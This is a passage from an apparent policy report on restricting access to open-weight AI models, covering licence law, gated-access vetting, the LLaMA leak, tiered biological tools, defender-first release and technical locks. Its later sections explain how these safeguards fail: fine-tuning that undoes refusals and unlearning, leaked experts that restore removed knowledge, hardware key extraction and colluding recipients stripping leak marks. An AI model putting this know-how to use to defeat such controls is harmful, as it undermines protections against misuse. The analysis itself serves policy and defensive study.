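The legal force of these terms depends largely on whether anyone owns copyright in model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable under American law. Copyright protects original expression by a human author. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but an automatic procedure sets the values of the weights. The cost of training does not change this, because the US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not create copyright.

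Copyright protects expression, not the method that produced it, and nobody at the company chose any individual weight for its expressive value. This makes it hard for a developer to claim copyright in the weights by arguing that its choices of data and design are creative and shape the finished weights.

Even if copyright covers weights, breaking a licence restriction may not always infringe it. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement. Another appeals court limited this idea in 2010, in *MDY v. Blizzard*. It held that players who used a forbidden cheating program in an online game had broken their contract but not infringed copyright, because the ban did not concern copying or any other exclusive right of the copyright owner. A court could treat a ban on military use the same way.

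### What contract law adds

A developer without a copyright in its model weights can still sue a user for breach of contract, but only if the user agreed to one. Clicking an "accept" button is good evidence of agreement, while downloading the weights from a public page without clicking one is weaker evidence. American courts disagree about whether a contract can restrict copying that copyright law permits. One appeals court enforced such a contract in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), while another found that a claim over copied song lyrics in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) was in substance a copyright claim and dismissed it.

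Damages can also be hard to prove. If a cloud company hosts Mistral Large 4 without a licence, Mistral can point to the fee it would have charged. Meta's loss is harder to measure when someone uses a free model for a forbidden purpose, so a court might find a breach and award very little.

Contract law is weakest against someone who got the weights from a third party. The judge in *ProCD* observed that the seller's terms would not bind a person who found a copy of the program in the street. Copyright binds everyone, so if it protects weights, a person who downloads an unofficial copy needs the developer's permission just as the first user did. If it does not, that person may owe the developer nothing.

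Developers try to word their licences so that they also bind people who receive a model from another user. Mistral AI's research licence, for example, grants rights directly to each such recipient, so that each has an agreement with Mistral. This works if the recipient accepts the licence, but Mistral cannot create a contract with someone who has never seen the terms.

### Enforcement so far

When Henderson and Lemley wrote their paper, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. Companies had instead suspended accounts on their hosted services.

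Takedown notices are more common than lawsuits because they do not require a judge. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked it. In March 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a program that downloaded the leaked files. GitHub removed the program, but the weights continued to circulate. Mistral responded more mildly in January 2024 when a customer's employee leaked one of its models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster consider crediting Mistral.

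Licence terms also disappear as people modify and republish models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that models adapted from other models also tend to move to more permissive licences, often in violation of the original terms. The original developer's conditions still apply to a relicensed model, but a user who sees only the new licence has no reason to follow them.

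Large companies also mislabel licences. NVIDIA's (2026) trial page for Kimi K3 lists the licence as "Modified MIT", although Willison notes that Moonshot had stopped using that name. A reader who relied on the label might look up the K2 terms and miss the clause about hosts. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to investigate the licensing history of any weights they obtain through an intermediary, which few hobbyists will do.

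Restrictions on hosts work better because hosts are few, visible and keen to stay on good terms with the developer. Outlook Business's *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot has already signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller cloud platforms. Few customers can afford to run a model as large as K3 themselves, so agreements with the main hosts cover much of its commercial use.

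A host can also pass restrictions on to its customers. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, makes its customers agree not to use the models or their outputs to build competing AI systems. Those terms do not bind anyone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face instead.

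## Vetting recipients before they receive the weights

People excluded by a licence can still get the files. To keep the weights from them, a developer has to check recipients before the download and then rely on everyone it approves to keep the files private.

### From application to download

Vetting begins with an application. Hugging Face calls a model "gated" if its author requires users to apply for access. According to *Gated models*, Hugging Face's guide for authors, applicants must share at least a username and an email address. The author can also ask about their employer, country and intended use.

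The developer then has to check whether the answers are true. An email address from an institution suggests that the applicant works or studies at that institution, and a video call or a passport gives better evidence of identity. Publications can show that an applicant who claims to be a biologist is one.

Next, the developer compares the applicant's name and employer with lists of excluded parties, such as the US Entity List. This check depends on the previous one, because it only catches people who give their real names. The lists also mostly name organisations, whereas Hugging Face grants access to individuals, so the employer is often the only link between an applicant and a list, and an applicant who leaves it out might get through. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an applicant called hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of an image model and gave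 an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology. The institute has been on the Entity List since 2020, although Meta's reason for the refusal is not public.

A successful applicant accepts an agreement, usually by clicking a button. For riskier models, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests requiring a signature. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats.

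Once approved, an applicant can download the weights and pass copies on. The developer can withdraw its approval later, but this only blocks further downloads from the official page. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user complained that several requests for Llama models had gone unanswered. Another user suggested downloading an ungated copy that the company Unsloth had uploaded. Llama's licence allows users to republish the model, so the copy was probably lawful, but anyone who knew about it could skip Meta's review.

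### Automatic and reviewed approval

Many gated models involve no review. By default, Hugging Face approves requests automatically, giving people access as soon as they share their contact details. Under manual approval, the model's author accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user cannot apply again. Authors can also screen requests elsewhere and send their decisions to Hugging Face with a script, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2.

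Castro (2024), in the Center for Data Innovation's comment to NTIA, argued that a gated model with automatic approval should count as "widely available". He borrowed the test from American tax rules, which treat a public document from a charity or other tax-exempt organisation as widely available if the organisation tells people where to find it and anyone can download an exact copy without a fee or special equipment. Automatic approval hardly affects whether a model meets that test, since everyone who fills in the form can still download the weights.

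Castro is right about named people, since an automatic form accepts a false name as readily as a real one. The form can still exclude users by location. Hugging Face lets gated models' authors block users whose internet addresses are in the European Union, and organisations on its most expensive plan can block other countries or regions. Users can get round these blocks by connecting through a server in another country. The form also gives the author a list of names, email addresses and request times, which may help the author warn users about a fault in the model.

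Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a setting that lets an organisation approve a user once for a whole group of models, including models it adds later. A developer that vetted someone lightly for a weak model could therefore give the same person a much stronger one without another check.

Reviewed access can still be broad. In its comment to NTIA, Hugging Face distinguished the breadth of access from its scale. An independent organisation could approve well-motivated research projects from many fields, which would let a wide range of critics examine a model without giving access to a large number of people. Hugging Face wanted some of these critics to have no ties to the developer, because a developer that chooses its own reviewers may avoid awkward ones.

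### The LLaMA leak

Meta required people to apply for access to its first LLaMA models and said it would decide case by case. It announced the language models, which had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, in *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) and released them under a licence for non-commercial research. Applications were open to academics and to people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world.

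A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread through BitTorrent, and CyberScoop found a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the link.

The leaker had mistakenly left what appeared to be their own Meta download link in the files. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found the link while looking through the partly downloaded files and announced it. Strangers could then get the leaked model directly from Meta's servers, much faster than through BitTorrent, until Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser then spent about 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his download program to use the new copy.

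GitHub removed this program after Meta's copyright notice. Meta kept its approach. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the leak had happened. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), which announced the letter, describes the company's vetting and safeguards as apparently "minimal". Better identity checks might not have helped, though. The leaker may have been an approved researcher who gave Meta their real identity, and such checks don't reveal whether someone believes that model weights should be free to all.

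### The chance of at least one leak

The LLaMA leak required only one untrustworthy recipient, and the chance of having one grows with the number of people approved. Suppose a developer gives the weights to *n* recipients, each of whom leaks them with probability *p*. Each recipient keeps them private with probability 1 − *p*. If the recipients act independently, the chance that all of them do so is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

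**1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Chance that each recipient leaks (*p*) | 50 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The values of *p* are invented, and one case, the LLaMA leak, is not enough to estimate a real one. The table is still useful because the result depends so heavily on *n*. To keep the chance of a leak below 5% with 10,000 recipients, a developer would need recipients of whom only about one in 195,000 would leak the weights. This is a problem for Castro's definition, which ignores the number of recipients. A model given to 10,000 carefully reviewed recipients would not count as widely available under his test, but it might well be widely available within months.

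A count of recipients should include everyone who can copy the files. If fifty companies each give twenty employees access, there are 1,000 recipients. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is 63%, whereas counting only the companies would give 4.9%. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model.

Recipients are unlikely to be independent. One attacker may break into several of them through the same software flaw, and all of them will be more tempted to leak a model that many people want. Leaks then come in clusters, and the formula overstates the average risk. Suppose that nine models in ten never leak because nobody wants them, while each recipient of the tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking it. The average *p* is still 0.001, but with 1,000 recipients the chance that a randomly chosen model leaks is about 10%, not the formula's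 63%. The tenth model is still almost certain to leak, and developers are most likely to vet recipients for the models that people want most.

Some recipients are more likely to leak the weights than others. One recipient with poor security and a 20% chance of leaking is a greater risk than 200 recipients with a 0.1% chance each, because the chance that at least one of the 200 leaks is about 18%. The average chance of a leak per recipient will probably rise as a developer approves more people, because it can interview 50 applicants but could hardly interview 10,000.

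### What tracing adds

Presser expected Meta to identify the leaker by comparing the link in the files with Meta's records. This would have been possible only because the leaker forgot to remove the link. Without such a link, a developer can tell from the files which recipient leaked them only if it has hidden a different mark in each copy.

Where leaks can be traced, fear of discovery may lower *p*, the chance of a leak from any one recipient. If it halved *p* from 0.001 to 0.0005, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients would fall from 63% to 39%. Among 10,000 recipients, it would still be above 99%. Tracing is therefore most useful for moderately sized groups whose members have jobs or contracts to lose. It does little to deter a thief who steals a copy from an honest recipient, because the copy would be traced to that recipient.

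### Biological design models

The case for vetting is often thought strongest for AI models that design biological molecules or predict their behaviour. Vaccine developers use these tools to learn how a virus spreads or escapes immunity, and a malicious user might use the same information to design a more harmful one. A single misuser could do enormous harm, which justifies expensive checks. Few tools are likely to be this dangerous, and most people with a good reason to use them belong to institutions that can vouch for them. Keeping the group of recipients small also lowers the chance of a leak.

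Some developers already treat holders of the weights differently from other users. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, on its servers, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Carter and Butchello point out that companies make such decisions partly for commercial reasons.

Their framework divides biological tools into four risk levels and sets looser conditions for hosted access than for access to the full model (the code, training data and weights).

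| Risk | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | A general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has tested in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
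| High | A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Users show that they are legitimate by giving a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Those who must also give a reason for their request have to take a call or have their identity documents checked, and must show that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the reviewer looks at grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. Companies can qualify on the same terms as universities, and the criteria do not mention nationality.

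People who receive the full model of a low-risk tool may share it only with other legitimate users. Recipients of medium- and high-risk tools may not share them at all. Carter and Butchello also suggest letting approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads. This would largely solve the problem of leaks, but scientists would have to rely on the operator to keep the system running.

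Vetting can be unfair. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to assess the evidence rather than an automatic check. Another warned that some scientists might be afraid to identify themselves in case their research interests led to funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign scientists might also find it hard to take part if an American government laboratory ran the system.

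Vetting is also expensive. An academic group that builds a useful model may have no money for lawyers or for staff to read applications, and its members often leave after a few years. Many journals and funders also expect scientists to publish their data and tools. A shared platform could spread the costs, and *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* asks funders to pay for new ones. Yassif, of NTI, writes that NTI will next define the risk levels clearly and help build a demonstration platform. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, plans tiered access to its own collection of data and AI tools. Its users will include researchers, vaccine manufacturers and public health officials.

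Another proposal, published in *Science*, would govern the data that developers use to train these models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia post, compares it with NTI's framework. The two overlap because someone with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can produce an equivalent model without receiving the weights.

### The comparison with licensed laboratories

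Governments already vet people who work with dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory must register before holding any pathogen on an official list. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit the site. If the government withdraws the registration, the laboratory has to transfer or destroy its stock.

The comparison between pathogens and model weights holds in part, because a laboratory can grow more of a pathogen, much as a user can copy a file. But growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, and someone has to transport it, whereas people anywhere can download a file once it is posted online. An inspector can also examine a laboratory's freezers and records, but cannot tell whether an employee took a copy of the weights home.

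NTI's framework is less strict than laboratory licensing, and less strict even than the checks used by companies that make DNA to order. When a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello base their checks on this practice but ask for less, partly because an AI tool supplies designs, not physical material. A person who designs a dangerous sequence still has to get someone to make it, and the DNA company may refuse.

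That second check is weaker if the AI tool can help defeat it. The argument for lighter vetting relies on the check, so it is unconvincing for tools of this kind. A Microsoft study published in *Science* tested whether AI tools could disguise sequences so that DNA companies would fail to recognise them. The researchers decided that some of their tools and data could help people get round the screening, so Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, now offer that material through tiered access.

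### Releasing a model to defenders first

Vetting can also be temporary. A developer can give a powerful model first to people who protect computer systems, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, calls this "differential access". It recommends that developers promote open access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to medium-risk ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders.

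The report argues that refusing everyone access to a model can harm defenders more than attackers. A hostile state may steal a model or build its own, and criminals can wait for an open one. If defenders have nothing comparable in the meantime, they will be unprepared when the attacks come. The report therefore recommends that developers find some way to help defenders even when a model is too dangerous for anyone else.

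Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was worried the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure their software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

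Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

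Anthropic never gave its partners the weights of Mythos Preview. They used the model through Anthropic's servers or those of cloud companies, so nobody at a partner organisation could post the weights online. Anthropic could also end any partner's access. In June 2026, a US government directive suspended all access to two of Anthropic's newer models.

An open-weight developer could offer defenders hosted access in the same way and publish the weights afterwards. Sending defenders the weights early would help mainly when their code is too sensitive to put on another company's server. It would also risk a leak, though this would do less lasting damage than a leak of a model meant to stay restricted, because the developer was going to publish the weights anyway.

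### How long a head start lasts

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The British estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities suggests an even shorter head start. That interval, counted from the launch of Project Glasswing, ended between August and November 2026. But the estimate is an average, and a model as far ahead as Mythos Preview may take longer to match.

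The developer of a leading open model has less time to give vetted recipients a head start. Comparable closed models have usually been on the market for some months, and the head start ends as soon as any competitor publishes an equally good open model. A developer that waits longer than its competitors loses users without protecting anyone. A delay of several months would probably need an agreement among the main open developers, most of which are Chinese.

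Anthropic reports that the slow part of fixing software flaws is no longer finding them but checking them, telling the software's maintainers and getting repairs to users. Suppose a rival model appears after six months. If defenders need one month to find and confirm a flaw, two to repair it and four to get users to install the repair, the last users are still exposed for a month. Publishing the repair can put them at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw.

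A delay also leaves some defenders without help. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities remain vulnerable while they wait for the best tools, as attackers continue to develop or acquire their own. This is a good reason to widen the first group quickly, but a weaker reason to publish the weights immediately, because many hospitals could not turn them into working defences within a few weeks. Lawfare similarly criticises Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for having no concrete plan to turn access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

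### Whether trusted lists favour large companies

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world. They received free credits and a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Early access could also help security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks improve the products they sell. A start-up in the same market may reasonably see the choice of partners as a subsidy to its rivals.

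The main defence is that large companies and open-source foundations maintain software that everyone else uses. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a village school benefits as much as a bank. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* accepts that this spreads the benefits widely, but found that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed this criticism by adding organisations in power, water and healthcare.

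Besides shared software, *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to abandoned programs, browser extensions and the improvised systems of small teams as needing protection. Nobody on a list of major suppliers is responsible for these systems, and the owners may have neither the tools nor the staff to look for flaws. Local governments and small open-source projects could therefore face better-equipped attackers without getting better defences.

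Developers can reduce the advantage to incumbents by accepting applications instead of inviting partners. OpenAI's programme is open to vetted companies and independent security professionals. In October 2026, Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into a larger programme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security teams. Anthropic had earlier suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. That would also make it harder for a developer to reward its best customers with access. A fixed end date for restricted access would help too, because a start-up can survive a competitor's six-month lead more easily than a permanent one.

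Widening access to a hosted model is much easier than widening access to weights. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. If a developer sent weights to 200,000 recipients and each had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance, a leak would be practically certain.

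## Technical locks that limit what different users can do

Vetting fails once one approved recipient passes on the files. A developer might avoid this by building different levels of access into the weights, so that a vetted scientist can do more with the model than a stranger can.

Whoever holds the weights also controls the computer that runs them, so a lock works only if the holder lacks something, such as a key, a special chip or the dangerous knowledge itself.

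### Encrypted weights on approved hardware

A developer can encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The recipient needs a server with a protected area of memory that even the server's owner cannot normally open. When the server starts, its chip sends the developer a signed statement that the chip is genuine and running approved software, a step called remote attestation. The developer checks the statement and the recipient's identity, then sends the chip a key to decrypt the weights inside the protected memory. The recipient can ask the model questions and read its answers without seeing the weights.

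A hospital could use an encrypted model without its records leaving the building, but it could not inspect the weights and could fine-tune them only if the approved software allowed it. The developer can also set the decryption key to expire and refuse to renew it. A model released only in this form is not open-weight, even if anyone may download the encrypted file.

The protection slows the model only slightly. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed most typical queries by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

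The weakness of a hardware lock is that the recipient owns the machine and can tamper with it. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected memory of recent Intel and AMD server processors. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the secret keys that the chips use to prove they are genuine. An attacker with those keys can pass off an unprotected computer as an approved one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines Nvidia's protection.

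The attack requires physical access to the server. That is a small worry when a reputable cloud company owns it, but a serious one when the recipient is a foreign army with its own laboratory. After a single successful attack, the attacker can post the decrypted weights publicly.

### Restricted knowledge behind a secret phrase

A developer can also train a model to discuss certain subjects only with users who supply a credential. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, named after the command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers.

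The developer first chooses the restricted subjects and generates a key of ten random tokens. It then trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. For a question on a restricted subject, the better answer is a detailed reply if the key is present and a refusal if it is not. For all other questions, the helpful answer is the better one, with or without the key. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation.

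The researchers tested this on medicine, supposing that only licensed professionals should get medical answers. They used about 7,320 patient-doctor exchanges from an online forum, keeping a fifth for testing, and added 1,000 test questions on other subjects. They report that the key controlled access effectively and that the model kept its general abilities.

Nobody is likely to guess the key. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^10, or about 10^45, possible ten-token keys. But an authorised user can text the key to a friend, and the developer cannot change the lock on copies that people have already downloaded.

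Someone who has the weights may not need the key, because the medical knowledge is still in the model and the training only affects when the model outputs it. Fine-tuning can undo many such restrictions, including ordinary refusals.

The method is more useful on a provider's own servers, where customers cannot alter the weights. The provider can check a customer's account and then add the key to the prompt, so the customer never sees it. Liu and colleagues wanted to spare developers the expense of maintaining separate models for professionals and the public, and a hosted service could do that without releasing the weights.

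### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A stronger approach is to give the public a model without the dangerous knowledge. This is hard because ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject, such as virology, across the model's weights, so nobody can simply find it and delete it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which weights each training text can change.

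Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The developer reserves a small part of the model for a restricted subject. During training, texts on that subject change only the reserved part. For texts known to be about something else, the developer switches off the reserved part, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Texts whose subject is uncertain can change the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero in the public version and keeps the full version for vetted users.

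The researchers tested this on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. To find out how thoroughly they had removed the biology, they retrained the reduced model on it. The model took 350 steps to match one that had learned biology normally. A model trained without the articles on biology and neighbouring sciences also took 350 steps. When the researchers instead suppressed the biology after training, a method called unlearning, the model recovered in 50 steps.

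The technique also tolerates mislabelled texts. In another experiment, the team removed Spanish from a bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The reduced model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change that part too.

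One model can have several removable parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with separate parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Keeping or removing each of the four parts gives 16 possible versions from one training run, so a vaccine laboratory could have the virology part without the nuclear physics part. The team compared five versions, and the results were close to those of separate models trained on different selections of text, which would require five times as much computing.

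The largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, compared with about three trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, as in vaccine research.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

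Both methods require the developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to existing models. Many large models contain hundreds of small networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. The team added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the model used more for hazardous texts than for general ones. Further training moved the hazardous knowledge towards the new experts, which the team then deleted. Finally, the team applied a light form of unlearning to the remaining model.

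The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Full version for vetted users | 80.8% |
| New experts deleted, no unlearning | 62.9% |
| Public version | 32.4% |
| Public version, if the developer fine-tunes the full model before deleting the experts | 42.8% |
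| Public version, fine-tuned after the deletion | 63.0% |

The last row is the best guide to what happens after an open release, because a member of the public has only the reduced model to fine-tune. Fine-tuning restored about 60% of the points that the method had removed. The researchers had taken the life-science material out of the fine-tuning data and were not trying to restore the knowledge.

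The score of 63.0% is almost the same as the 62.9% before unlearning, and a second model had similarly close scores (64.6% and 64.3%). This suggests that deleting the experts had a lasting effect but fine-tuning reversed the unlearning. The third model, Google's Gemma 4, kept more of the benefit of unlearning, scoring 55.7% after fine-tuning against 70.2% before unlearning. The combined method still did better than unlearning alone, which left Qwen3.5 at 78.8% after the same fine-tuning.

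Legitimate users also lose some capability. Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Biology and health subjects accounted for most of the decline across the three models, so a medical student would notice it more than a lawyer would.

The deleted experts also have to stay secret. Putting them back into the public version of Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. They are only eight of the 264 experts the router can choose from in each layer, so a vetted recipient could restore the knowledge for everyone by leaking a small part of the model. A developer can avoid this risk by offering the full version only through its own servers.

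### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is not to train it on that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues automatically filtered out texts that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, and the team measured no loss of unrelated abilities.

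To serve two groups of users this way, a developer has to train one model on the filtered data for the public and another on the full data for vetted users. A second training run is extremely expensive for the largest models.

Filters also misclassify some texts. Shilov and colleagues note that one *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous. The filtering removed more than 8% of the training data. A stricter filter would remove more of the dangerous text, but also more ordinary biology.

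A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find, and gives little protection against anything a user can copy from a website.

Filtering may work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the larger ones fell further behind an unfiltered model on the filtered-out subjects. They suspect that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text.

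### What Moonshot's filter removed

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company found that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The company removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

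Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model has three attempts to take control of each program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

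| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only 9.5 points, about a sixth, of the 57.2 that the unfiltered version had gained on K3. The released model gained the rest without the material that Moonshot had cut.

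The filter may have removed so little partly because Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and the filter did not affect what K3 had already learned. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training. The kind of knowledge being filtered probably matters more than the timing. A model cannot easily work out an obscure fact about a virus from unrelated texts, but finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as repairing one. Removing all of those skills would make the model bad at programming, and few people would want to use it.

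Outside tests confirm that the released model is still highly capable at hacking. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filtered successor performs about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

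Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing open models beyond what the best closed ones could already do, but it did not claim to have made the model harmless. It also argued that defenders need such tools to check old code that rarely gets a security review. This argument is about marginal risk, and by the same reasoning the filter achieved little, because an attacker could recover about half of the missing 9.5 points by downloading DeepSeek's model.

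### Which locks survive a download

The designs differ in what the developer must still control after the public has the file.

| Design | What the developer must still control | What can defeat the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | The keys and the approved chips | Someone extracts the weights from a chip |
| Secret phrase | The phrase and the model itself | Someone shares the phrase or fine-tunes the model |
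| Removable part | The deleted part and the full version | Either one leaks, or further training restores the knowledge |
| Filtered training data | Any unfiltered version | That version leaks, or a user supplies the missing material |

Only the last two designs still restrict someone who has a readable copy of the public weights and no contact with the developer. They restrict everyone who has that copy equally, whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The developer distinguishes between users only when it decides who gets the full version, so it still has to vet users.

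People who fail the vetting lose less if a reduced public version still gives them most of the model. In the invented example used earlier, excluding 10,000 people was worthwhile only if it stopped at least 36% of the misusers. If the reduced version cuts each legitimate user's loss from $2,000 to $200, the break-even point falls to 3.6%. A developer could then justify a restriction that many misusers would evade, as long as the reduced version lacked the capabilities misusers wanted.

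### Marks that identify a leaker

A developer can add the hidden marks needed to trace a leak in at least two ways. It can change some of the weights very slightly, in a pattern that only it knows, or it can train each copy to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase, much as SudoLM trains a model to respond to a key. The developer needs the leaked file to check for the pattern, but it can check for the reply even if the model is running on someone else's server.

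Xu and colleagues tested secret phrases on eleven language models in 2024 and found that the models could still give the expected replies after fine-tuning. They wanted to prove who had made a model, which is easier than finding out who leaked it because every copy can carry the same mark.

A mark needs at least 14 bits, which allow 16,384 patterns, to tell 10,000 recipients apart. But a mark this short could easily lead the developer to blame an innocent recipient. If someone has scrambled the mark and the developer reads 14 random bits, there is a 61% chance that they match the mark of one of the 10,000 recipients. With 40 bits, the chance falls to about one in 110 million.

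Recipients who work together are harder to catch. Two of them can compare their copies, see which weights differ and change those before leaking the model. Developers can design marks that still identify at least one member of a small group, but the marks must be longer for larger groups.

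## Export controls by nationality, country and name

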